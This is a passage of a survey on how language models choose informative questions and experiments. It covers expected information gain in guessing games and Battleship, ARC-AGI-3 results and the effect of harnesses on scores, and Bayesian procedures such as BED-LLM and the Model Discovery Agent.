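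Without the list, reasoning made a much larger difference. Qwen3-8B won 94% of its games with reasoning and 8% without it, and the 30-billion-parameter models won 93% and 10%. The winners still needed about twice as many questions as they did with the list, probably because a model without the list doesn't know there are only 40 candidates. Asking whether the city is in Europe makes sense if the target could be any city in the world, but it reveals little if almost none of the 40 are there. Pedrozo and colleagues calculate the gain over the 40 cities in both conditions, so not knowing the hypothesis class lowers a model's score.

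They also extracted the questions that each model considered in its reasoning but did not ask. The models chose the best of their own candidates in only 19% to 36% of turns. However, the researchers ranked candidates by the information that each would have gained given the true city, which the model could not know, so a lucky guess at the city's name would have counted as the best question. With the list in view, the best candidates of the 30-billion-parameter model would have gained 1.40 bits on average, but the expected gain from a yes/no question is at most 1 bit. A fair test of the models' choices would compare the candidates' expected information gain (EIG).

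Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, did use EIG and compared models with people. In their version of Battleship, a player called the Captain tries to sink ships hidden on an 8×8 board. The Captain may fire up to 40 shots and ask a partner who can see the board up to 15 yes/no questions. The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people and had the models play on the same boards. They assumed that one answer in ten is wrong, so a question can have an EIG of at most 0.53 bits, as in the unreliable version of the threshold function.

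| Captain | Questions per game | EIG per question, in bits | Questions with no EIG | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.2 | 0.35 | 2.8% | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.9 | 0.24 | 18.5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1 | 0.30 | 14.6% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 0.2% | 0.72 |
| Program that asks nothing | 0 | – | – | 0.61 |

The targeting score combines the share of shots that hit a ship with the share of ship squares hit. By October 2025, GPT-5 asked more informative questions than the average participant and played better. The two weaker models asked many questions whose answers they could already have worked out.

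Much of the targeting score depends on choosing good shots. The program in the last row of the table never asks a question, yet it does as well as people by firing at the square it calculates is most likely to contain a ship. People also played far better than Llama 4 Scout, although the model's questions had a higher total EIG (number of questions times average EIG), at roughly 3.6 bits per game compared with 2.9 for people.

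An experiment in the same study confirms this. When software chose the question with the highest EIG from several that Llama 4 Scout had proposed, the average EIG nearly doubled, from 0.24 to 0.47 bits, but the targeting score rose only from 0.37 to 0.39. When software chose the shots and left the questions to the model, the score rose to 0.69. Grand and colleagues conclude that informative questions don't guarantee good play.

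### Good predictions without good experiments

A model can also predict well despite choosing less informative experiments. Gandhi and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on BoxingGym, whose ten simulated settings include locating the sources of a signal, tracking an epidemic and modelling how people judge moral dilemmas. GPT-4o had the lowest EIG regret and predicted well in several settings. Qwen2.5-32B had higher regret but still predicted well in some settings.

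One explanation is that the two scores measure different things. BoxingGym calculates EIG for the simulation's hidden parameters, while most of its tests score predictions. As with the threshold function, an experiment can reveal a lot about the parameters but little about the answers to the test questions. A model may also predict well from prior knowledge of how such systems usually behave.

Experiments did not always improve predictions. In BoxingGym, an error score of zero is equivalent to always predicting the average, and a negative score is better. After ten experiments, GPT-4o's error on the size of a falcon population had fallen from 1.95 to −0.57. But when it predicted whether people would choose a small reward now or a larger one later, its error rose from 0.32 to 0.87. When GPT-4o had a full description of each setting, its error fell over the experiments for seven of the 13 goals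 and rose for five, although several of these changes are small compared with the variation between runs.

The model often did worse when given a description of the setting than when given anonymous numbers. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this partly to strong assumptions that the model did not revise, such as that a signal fades evenly in all directions from the centre of the map. Letting GPT-4o write and fit statistical models did not reliably help either, because it tended to choose overly simple ones, such as straight lines for curved relationships.

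MT-InfoSeek includes two more cases in which good questions were not enough. In one, a game of 20 Questions, models whose questions had similar EIG differed considerably in how often they named the right object. Their uncertainty fell quickly at first, then levelled off when only a few similar objects remained. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same finished dialogue, the stronger ones identified the object more often, so some of the failures came from using the answers badly.

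The other case involves medical problems based on clinical guidelines, where an early finding determines which question is relevant next. Models that asked questions in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they eventually obtained every fact they needed. Since the order doesn't change what the facts imply, these models failed to use the information they had. Not understanding the guideline may cause both the wrong order and the lower accuracy.

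### Results from 2026 models

The models in most of these studies are at least a year old. More recent results come mainly from games with hidden rules. *DiG-bench* (August 2026) has 70 such games, each beaten by at least one person on a first attempt. The strongest model tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, beat 50 of them, and the weakest, Qwen 3.6 27B, beat one.

Two experiments show that much of the difficulty lies in finding the rules. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of the 70 games in DiG-bench without help and 69 after receiving a short description of the rules. *Witness* reports a similar result from September 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.8 on eight games when given a description of the rules, 34.1 points higher than with a general prompt of the same length. A second model still had substantial difficulty when given the rules.

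So carrying out a plan was rarely the obstacle for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 once they knew the rules. But a model that is given the rules no longer has to choose actions that would reveal them or infer them from what happens. These experiments don't separate the two tasks, so they don't show that the models chose their actions badly.

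## How efficiently do models learn an unfamiliar interactive environment?

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The agent knows it is playing a game and should try to win, but it has to discover both the rules and the goal by playing. Between March and November 2026, the best official score rose from 0.5% to 100%. Much of the rise came from better models, but a large part came from software that let them remember more.

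### Playing without instructions

On each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions don't help. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy tutorial. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers used only ideas that people have without schooling, such as simple geometry, gravity and objects that collide. They avoided letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go".

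The designers also tried to prevent lucky wins, aiming for a player who acts at random to win a level at most once in 10,000 tries, with exceptions for tutorials. In the public game ls20, a random player wins the first level once in 355 tries.

In another public game, cd82, the screen shows a container and, in the top left corner, a small picture. Suppose the agent presses the ACTION3 key and the container rotates, then presses ACTION5 and paint pours out. The agent now knows what these two keys do, but it still has to work out that the container's position decides where the paint goes and that the aim is to reproduce the picture. From then on, it carries out a plan, turning the container to the correct side, applying the paint and repeating this until the painted image matches the picture.

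The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises the ARC Prize Foundation's review of 160 runs by Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had learned what ACTION3 did by its fourth step and what ACTION5 did by its sixth, but it never worked out the rest. Its early queries in that game were informative, but it failed at forming a hypothesis from the answers. In another game, Opus 4.7 found the right combination of moves at step 23, then pursued the wrong goal and tracked a progress bar that didn't exist. GPT-5.5 mistook the game ls20 for the arcade game Breakout and wasted its actions on that theory.

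### Which games does each score cover?

The foundation divides the games into three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics.

Its official leaderboard leaves out scores on the public games because developers can prepare for them. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. Even without such replaying, scores on the public games may not predict leaderboard scores. ARC Prize reported that the developer of one prize-winning competition entry found them unreliable for this purpose.

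The table also separates scores by harness, the software that passes observations to a model, stores its memory and carries out its actions. The standard harness keeps the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises long histories.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
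| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Public | OpenAI's own | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | Semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |
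| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | Semi-private | Provider adapter | 100% |

The ranking of models in March means little, because scores were so low that results on a few early levels can change the order. At launch, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.25% for Opus 4.6. The foundation's April report puts Opus first with 0.50% and Gemini second with 0.40%.

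The July score for Opus 5 may be too low. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), the foundation had little time and tested the model only at its "high" reasoning setting, not the maximum.

In September, the foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This figure must come from runs with the adapter, because the scoring baseline is also a median, and a model that beat it on 96% of levels would score far above the 62.7% that Astra achieved with the standard harness.

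ARC Prize's *Results* confirms GPT-6.2's 100% score and dates it 17 November, but doesn't name the harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, covers the foundation's 4 December announcement and attributes the score to the adapter. He also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% with the standard harness. The foundation's list shows only the 97.5% score, in the same column as Opus 5's 30.2% with the standard harness, so readers can easily compare scores from different harnesses.

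The benchmark no longer distinguishes the strongest models when they use the adapter, but it still separates weaker ones. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% and a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 5.8%. Tufa Labs, the winner of the 2026 competition, scored 72.56% on the fully private games with a system that runs offline.

### Two settings that changed what the model remembered

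In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished a Pokémon game, did badly on the simple-looking puzzles in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) names two features of the official harness as causes.

First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game again each time. Second, when the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could see at most 42 grids. People take about 50 actions on one level of the public game vc33. An agent that can no longer see what an earlier action revealed may need another action to find it out again.

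OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two changes.

This test does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol was better than Opus 5, because the two models were scored on different sets of games. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with OpenAI's harness, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared these scores directly. With the standard harness, Sol's semi-private score was 59% of its public score. If the same proportion held for OpenAI's harness, Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games. That is a rough guess, and Opus 5 might also have scored higher with a better harness.

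The foundation's tests of Astra show a large effect on the semi-private games themselves. They also vary how much the model reasons before it acts. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* supplies the score without reasoning:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
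| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | – | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning switched off than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. The adapter should have had little private reasoning to preserve in that setting, so much of its benefit probably comes from keeping a better record of the game. But the model could still have reasoned in its visible replies.

### Which harness should count?

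The foundation originally wanted to test models with as little added software, or harness, as possible. It argued that testing with a specially built harness measures the intelligence of the people who built it, and that a generally intelligent system wouldn't need such help. In one experiment, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried these on the other public games. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

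This is good evidence against harnesses that contain strategies for particular games, but OpenAI's settings contain no information about the games. OpenAI argued that it trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with these settings, so a test that removes the reasoning doesn't represent how they work in practice.

There is also a case for giving every model the same harness, because if each company chooses its own, a difference in scores may come from the software. The choice of harness can even change which model ranks higher. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 100% to 97.7% on the foundation's list. However, an identical harness puts a model that relies on its earlier reasoning at a disadvantage compared with one that writes good notes.

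François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, acknowledged in July that different settings could make comparisons less fair, but considered this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported". The foundation now publishes results for both harnesses, which seems the best solution. The adapter score is better evidence of what a company's system can discover when it keeps its memory, while the standard score is better for comparing models under the same restrictions. As TNW points out, the fair comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is therefore 7.8% with 62.7%, not 99.9%.

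### Exploring and carrying out a plan

The score combines exploring with carrying out a plan, so agents with equal scores can learn at very different rates. In the earlier example, the human baseline was 30 actions and an informed player needed 20. Suppose one agent explores for 10 actions and then plays perfectly, taking 20 more, while another discovers the rules in 2 actions but plays clumsily and takes 28 more. Both score 100%, although the second agent learned the rules in a fifth as many actions.

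Labelling each action as one or the other wouldn't fully solve this, because an action can do both. An agent that turns the container in cd82 and pours to see what happens may also paint the correct part of the picture. An evaluator could instead have the agent play the same level again with its memory intact, and treat the drop in actions as a rough estimate of how many it had spent learning.

The weighting of levels adds to the problem. In a six-level game, the first level, where the agent has to learn the basic controls, counts for about 5% of the score, and the last two together count for 52%. Later levels can introduce new rules, but they also require the agent to combine what it has already learned, so a high score depends heavily on how well the agent uses rules after discovering them.

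Astra probably improved at both. It used 51.7% fewer actions than people on average, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Better exploration alone could explain this only if more than half of people's actions were exploration. Because level scores are capped, they don't show the full size of this advantage.

The baseline leaves out people who didn't finish the level, so a score of 100% does not mean average human performance. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. The foundation says people can solve every game, but its requirement was that at least two of the ten people who tried a game finished it.

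### Thinking instead of acting

Astra's results show how far reasoning, which doesn't count against the score, can replace actions. In the standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% with medium reasoning to 62.7% with maximum reasoning. The total cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model finished games in fewer actions and so was called less often. It is unclear from the scores whether the model chose more informative actions, drew better conclusions from them or planned better.

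Writing the rules as a program, as the agent in *Schema* does, is a particularly effective way to replace actions with computation. Suppose a level in a game like cd82 takes six pours, each from one of four container positions. There are then 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sequences. An agent with an accurate program can test all of them without taking any actions in the game, then play one that works. It can also check a new version of the program against every screen it has already seen, without taking any more actions.

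The program can still be wrong about situations the agent hasn't met. Two programs may both match every screen so far but make different predictions about the next level. To choose between them, the agent needs to take an action for which they predict different results, and the shortest winning plan may not include one.

Astra seems to do something similar in its own reasoning. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote game mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. Faisal reports that the foundation's top paper prize went to Alexis Fox and co-authors, who gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code. Like the provider adapter, this gives the agent better access to old answers.

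### Seeing the game

People see the games as pictures, but the models in these tests received each grid as text. Two cells that touch vertically on a screen are at least 64 characters apart in the text, so shapes are harder to recognise. A model could therefore play poorly because it misreads the grid, even if it explores sensibly.

The foundation concluded from Opus 4.6's success on TR87 that perception was not what limited frontier models. The result shows that the model could read TR87 well enough to win with the right strategy, but not that it could do the same for BP35, where it scored zero in both conditions. Opus 4.7's imaginary progress bar and GPT-5.5's confusion of ls20 with Breakout suggest that some models misinterpreted the screen, although both models also had trouble with rules whose effects they had seen correctly. A better test would give the agent an accurate list of the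 objects and their positions on each turn, without the rules. If its score rose sharply, perception was a large part of the problem.

### Discovering rules or recognising them

An agent needs few queries if it already expects the right rules. This helps in practice, but it makes a low action count weaker evidence that the agent can learn something new. The foundation keeps its test games secret for this reason, but a company can still train a model on thousands of similar games. The foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not, with its earlier benchmarks. Its prompt to Gemini 3 didn't say which colour each number stood for, but the model used the correct colours in its reasoning.

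Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The foundation credited the model's higher score to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares that score with results from Witness, the private benchmark of interactive puzzles described earlier. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Claude Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

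Two of the Witness puzzles suggest why. In one with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it can't have learned them by acting. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who created Witness, says this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, but that his benchmark can't identify what data Anthropic used. The smaller gain could also reflect differences in the puzzles or the scoring, and two puzzles are too few to settle the question. It's also unclear how much training on similar games helped the later models that scored close to 100%, since their developers knew the format too. Testing those models on Witness with the harness they used for ARC-AGI-3 would show how much of their advantage carries over to other kinds of games.

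## Do explicit Bayesian procedures choose better queries than the model alone?

In most of the studies so far, the language model chose its own queries. Another approach puts the model inside a larger program. The model suggests hypotheses and queries, and the program calculates the expected information gain (EIG) of each query and asks the one with the highest EIG. With models from 2024, this greatly improves success in guessing games, partly through better queries and partly through better record-keeping. In some tests, however, it made no improvement.

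### One round of BED-LLM

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, apply this approach to 20 Questions. On each turn, their program does the following:

1. It asks the model for a varied list of targets that fit the answers so far, aiming for at least 15.
2. It checks each target against every earlier question. If the model gives the actual answer a probability below 0.2 for that target, the program drops the target. It treats the rest as equally likely.
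3. It asks the model for 15 questions that would divide the remaining targets.
4. For each pair of question and target, it reads the probability of each answer from the model's output probabilities. From these, it estimates each question's EIG.
5. It asks the question with the highest EIG and records the answer. Targets that fit the new answer stay on the list for the next turn.

Suppose the hidden animal is already known to have a backbone. The model proposes eight animals, and the filter removes the octopus and the honey bee. The model then suggests two questions about the remaining six. The table gives made-up probabilities of a "yes".

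| | Is it a bird? | Is it large? |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 0 | 0.75 |
| Penguin | 1 | 0.75 |
| Eagle | 1 | 0.75 |
| Bat | 0 | 0.25 |
| Frog | 0 | 0.25 |
| Goldfish | 0 | 0.25 |
| Entropy of predicted answer, in bits | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Average entropy if the animal were known | 0 | 0.81 |
| EIG, in bits | 0.92 | 0.19 |

The answer to "Is it large?" is harder to predict, but mainly because "large" is vague, so the program asks "Is it a bird?" If the answer is no, the penguin and the eagle drop out and the entropy falls from 2.58 bits to 2. The model may then add a snake and a horse, which would bring the entropy back to 2.58 bits. The entropy of the list is therefore a poor measure of how much the program has learned.

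The filter is also cruder than Bayes' rule. Suppose the program had asked "Is it large?" and the answer was no. Bayes' rule would lower the dolphin's probability from 1/6 to 1/12 and raise the frog's to 1/4. The filter would keep all six animals as equally likely, because the answer "no" has a probability of at least 0.25 for each of them. The EIG of 0.19 bits is the expected gain from a Bayesian update, which the program doesn't perform. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their update lies somewhere between Bayes' rule and the model's own revision of its guesses.

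### Gains in 20 Questions

Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 miscellaneous things. The questioner knew the category but not the list of targets. In the main test, a second copy of the same model answered the questions. The questioner succeeded if its best guess after 20 questions was right. The table gives average success over the three categories.

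| Model | Direct prompting | Prompted to reason first | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 15% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36% | 37% | 63% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 35% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 36% | 48% | 80% |

BED-LLM did better than direct prompting for every model in every category. The gain ranged from 16 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 8B on "things", to 72 points, for Mistral Large on "celebrities". The average gain is 40.4 points in the detailed results but 37.4 in the paper's text. The advantage remained when a different model answered the questions.

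The filter also improves the final guess, so better questions account for only part of these gains. Choudhury and colleagues ran several variants that help separate the two effects. The averages below cover all six models and three categories.

| Method | Average success |
|---|---|
| BED-LLM | 71% |
| Choose the question with the least predictable answer | 58% |
| Choose the question that splits the list most evenly | 55% |
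| Let the model choose from the candidate questions | 39% |
| Direct prompting | 30% |
| Choose by EIG, without the filter | 27% |

The fairest test of question choice keeps the filter and has the model pick from candidate questions generated in the same way. Average success in this variant was 39%, compared with 71% when the program picked by EIG. So the models could propose good questions but were bad at recognising the best one.

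EIG did not help without the filter. The models often proposed targets that contradicted earlier answers. In one game, GPT-4o mini suggested Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after learning that the person was male. A question that splits such targets evenly can have a high EIG but may reveal nothing about the targets that are still possible.

The gains were smaller in a second task, in which the model asked five multiple-choice questions about a user's taste in films and then recommended ten films. Another model played 200 users, each with a written profile, and rated the recommendations. It rated BED-LLM's recommendations higher than those from direct prompting, but choosing the question with the least predictable answer brought no improvement over direct prompting. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question about ice cream, whose answer is hard to predict but unrelated to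 the user's taste in films.

### Splitting possible solutions

*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for vague requests. Suppose a user wants a function that sorts names but doesn't say how to treat capital letters. The program samples several solutions that fit the request, asks the model for clarifying questions and picks the one that divides the solutions most evenly.

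Kobalczyk and colleagues treat all the candidate solutions as equally likely because the model's preferences may differ from the user's. They also assume that each solution implies exactly one answer to each question. Under these assumptions, among questions with the same number of possible answers, the one that splits the solutions most evenly has the highest expected information gain (EIG). Questions with more possible answers can provide more information, but they prefer questions with few answers because these are easier for the user.

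In 20 Questions and in code generation, this method worked better than asking the model to reason about which question was best. The even-split variant in Choudhury and colleagues' table is their version of this method with their filter added, and they report that it did far better than the original.

### Identifying programs

Chan and Cotterell's method, described earlier, uses EIG to choose between groups of equivalent programs. They tested it on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions. The algorithm starts with 64 programs sampled from a language model, weights them and removes any that contradict an answer. It stops once one group has more than half of the total weight.

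They compared it with an agent in which the model chooses the inputs and decides when to stop. Each run began with one example and allowed up to 30 in total. The table also includes a version that chooses inputs at random and a method that makes no queries. This last method samples 112 programs and returns one from the largest group that fits the first example.

| Model | Agent | No queries | Random inputs | EIG |
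|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.4% | 15.9% | 15.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.0% | 18.3% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.9% | 17.5% | 21.3% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.0% | 22.4% | 35.3% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6.3% | 16.0% | 24.3% | 24.1% |
| Ministral 8B | 23.9% | 14.8% | 15.6% | 17.1% |

The algorithm beat the agent for five of the six models, but choosing inputs by EIG was hardly more accurate than choosing them at random. For four models, even the method without queries beat the agent. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from sampling many programs and discarding the ones that failed, not from choosing better queries.

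EIG did need about one fewer example per run than random inputs. There was little room for a larger reduction, because runs that returned a program had seen only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the first. The published averages mostly reflect how often runs failed. They are much higher, such as 9.0 for Qwen2.5 7B, which fits with counting each failed run as 30 examples.

With Ministral 8B, the algorithm was less accurate than the agent. In all of these tests, the agent had the advantage of being able to submit up to two draft programs and receive a counterexample if they were wrong.

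### Training a model to ask well

Running a search on every turn is slow. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, instead trained a model to ask informative questions directly. The model plays eight continuations of three questions each from the same point in a game of 20 Questions, and training favours the continuations that score above the average of the eight.

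The score combines the expected information gain (EIG) of the first question with points for finding the target. A correct guess earns 5 points, and any other question loses 1. For the first half of training, the researchers used only these points, because the untrained model rarely made specific guesses.

Two sizes of Qwen2.5 were trained on 1,000 targets in 20 categories, then tested on animals and plants, which were not among those categories. Each model had to name the target within 20 questions. The untrained models were also tested with the study's own version of BED-LLM.

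| Model and category | Untrained | Trained | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
| 7B, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14B, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| 14B, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

Training helped the smaller model far more than the larger one. It didn't slow the models down, whereas BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long per game.

On animals, BED-LLM lowered the larger model's success rate from 35.0% to 26.4%. This is the clearest case of the explicit procedure doing harm, but the cause is uncertain. Hartmann and colleagues' version makes the program guess as soon as fewer than three candidates remain, while the original normally waits until there is only one. If the target isn't among the remaining candidates, early guesses waste questions.

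The study also doesn't show that rewarding EIG caused the improvement. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test that reward separately from the points for correct guesses, and those points could explain why the trained 7B model made specific guesses earlier. There was little sign that the models learned a more general skill. On the medical benchmark MediQ, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger one.

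### Hypotheses in words and code

The hypotheses can also be rules instead of objects. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) represents each hypothesis as a short description, such as "numbers ending in 3", and a Python program that applies it. After each observation, a language model revises some of the hypotheses. The software then gives more weight to rules with short descriptions and programs that match the data.

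Their main aim was to model how people think. In the game Zendo, players build arrangements of coloured shapes to discover a hidden rule. After seven such experiments, they judge whether eight new arrangements follow it. The method, run mainly with GPT-4, matched people's judgements better than a Bayesian model designed for the same data. Like people, it was better at recognising arrangements that broke the rule than ones that followed it. Beyond a certain point, more computation made the method less like people.

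This comparison covers people's judgements after the experiments, not their choice of experiments, so it doesn't show that people choose queries by EIG or that the method chooses better queries than people do.

A separate test did compare questions, using a shopping assistant that had to find out which product from a known list a customer wanted. The assistant gained more information per question and found the right product more often when it chose questions by EIG than when the model was prompted directly or told to reason first. A known list makes this easier than most real tasks, because the target is always among the hypotheses.

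### The Model Discovery Agent

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) applies the approach to simulated scientific experiments, where each hypothesis is a set of equations. The language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, only proposes equations. Other software fits and weights them, chooses the experiments and makes the predictions.

The weighting follows Bayes' rule. For a candidate model m with unknown constants θ, and data D from the experiments so far,

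$$P(m \mid D) \propto P(m) \int P(D \mid m, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid m)\, d\theta$$

The integral averages how well the equations explain the data over all plausible values of their constants, not just the best-fitting ones. This penalises unnecessary complexity because, although equations with many constants can fit almost anything, most settings of those constants fit the data badly and lower the average. If part of the system is hidden, the software must also average over what that part might have been doing.

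The agent then looks for the experiment with the highest EIG about which candidate is right. Since this is hard to calculate, it uses a simpler measure of how much the candidates' predictions disagree. Suppose two equations for the rate of a reaction remain, where C is the concentration of an ingredient:

$$r_1 = \frac{C}{1 + C} \qquad\qquad r_2 = 0.5\sqrt{C}$$

At C = 1, both predict a rate of 0.5, so an experiment there can't distinguish them. At C = 4, they predict 0.8 and 1.0, which noisy measurements might not separate. At C = 100, they predict 0.99 and 5, so one measurement should be enough to distinguish them.

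After each experiment, the agent checks how well its best model predicted the result, how well that model fits all the data, or both. If the error is too large, the agent asks the language model for new equations and shows it the data and, where available, the current candidates and their errors. The language model can keep modifying earlier equations, so it doesn't have to find the right ones in one attempt. To make a prediction, the agent uses either a weighted average of the candidates' predictions or the best candidate alone.

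Murphy tested the agent in three main settings:

- In ChemBench, it must find the equation for the rate of a reaction with seven inputs, such as temperature and acidity. There are 57 simulated reactions, and the agent has 25 experiments for each.
- In GlucoseBench, it models how glucose levels respond to inputs with a delay, using six experiments.
- In NeuronBench, it models a simulated nerve cell that behaves partly at random, using ten experiments.

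These totals include two or three experiments that the agent receives at the start. Murphy reports that the agent learned more than the baseline methods did from the same number of experiments. This result covers the whole system, so it doesn't by itself show that the agent chose better experiments. The advantage may come from the fitted equations predicting better than the alternatives.

To isolate the choice of experiments, Murphy tests the same predictor on data from two sources. The predictor is a language model that reads the results of past experiments and predicts the outcome of a new one without fitting equations. Either the language model itself or the agent chose those past experiments. Because the predictor is the same in both conditions, a consistent difference in accuracy must come from the experiments.

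Even this comparison depends on which predictor is used. The agent chooses experiments that distinguish between its own equations, but a predictor that uses no equations may need data spread more evenly over the inputs. The agent's experiments could therefore be the best ones for finding the right equation even if such a predictor did no better with them.

Murphy's examples from ChemBench show the method's strength and a weakness. Each example is a comparison between the agent and an earlier system, LLM-AutoSciLab, after 15 experiments. An error below 0.05 counts as a pass.

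| True law | Model Discovery Agent | LLM-AutoSciLab |
|---|---|---|
| Rate levels off as concentration rises | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| The same, with an inhibitor and a temperature effect | 0.033 | 0.750 |
| Rate follows a power of the concentration | 0.115 | 0.018 |

In the last case, the agent settled on an equation in which the rate levels off, although the true rate keeps rising. The two rates are almost the same at low concentrations, where the levelling off has hardly begun. LLM-AutoSciLab found a product of powers, which is close to the correct form. It also gave a product of powers for the law with an inhibitor, but that one included temperature to the power of 25.8 and failed badly.

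### What limits these methods

A Bayesian procedure can't select a hypothesis that the model never proposes, although its queries can reveal that every proposed hypothesis is wrong. In Chan and Cotterell's experiments with one starting example, between 13% and 49% of runs, depending on the model, ended because no sampled program fitted the answers. Another 34% to 63% settled on a wrong program. Accuracy was still rising when the sample grew from 64 programs to 256, which suggests that the smaller samples often lacked the correct program.

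The proposed hypotheses may also be too similar. When Choudhury and colleagues sampled 200 celebrities independently, most of the answers were the same few people, such as Vincent van Gogh. This distorts the EIG. If 12 of the 15 people on the list are painters, asking whether the person is a painter appears to give 0.72 bits, but it gives only 0.14 bits if painters make up 2% of the people it could actually be. BED-LLM generates the whole list at once and removes duplicates, which helps but doesn't guarantee a representative list.

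Simulated answers can also vary too little. Many methods assume that each hypothesis leads to exactly one answer. According to Choudhury and colleagues, these include active task disambiguation and *The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025), which keeps a shortlist of leading hypotheses without filtering out those that conflict with earlier answers. Assuming one answer per hypothesis hides any vagueness in the question. In the animal example, the simulator would answer yes to "Is it large?" for three animals and no for the other three. The question would appear to give a full bit instead of 0.19, and the program would choose it over "Is it a bird?".

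The amount of computation is a further limit. With 15 hypotheses and 15 questions, BED-LLM needs 225 sets of answer probabilities per turn. In Choudhury and colleagues' tests on animals with Qwen2.5 72B, BED-LLM took about 2.5 hours for all 100 games, compared with 26 minutes for direct prompting. That is less than six times as long, whereas Hartmann and colleagues measured 25 to 36 times as long with their version and smaller models.

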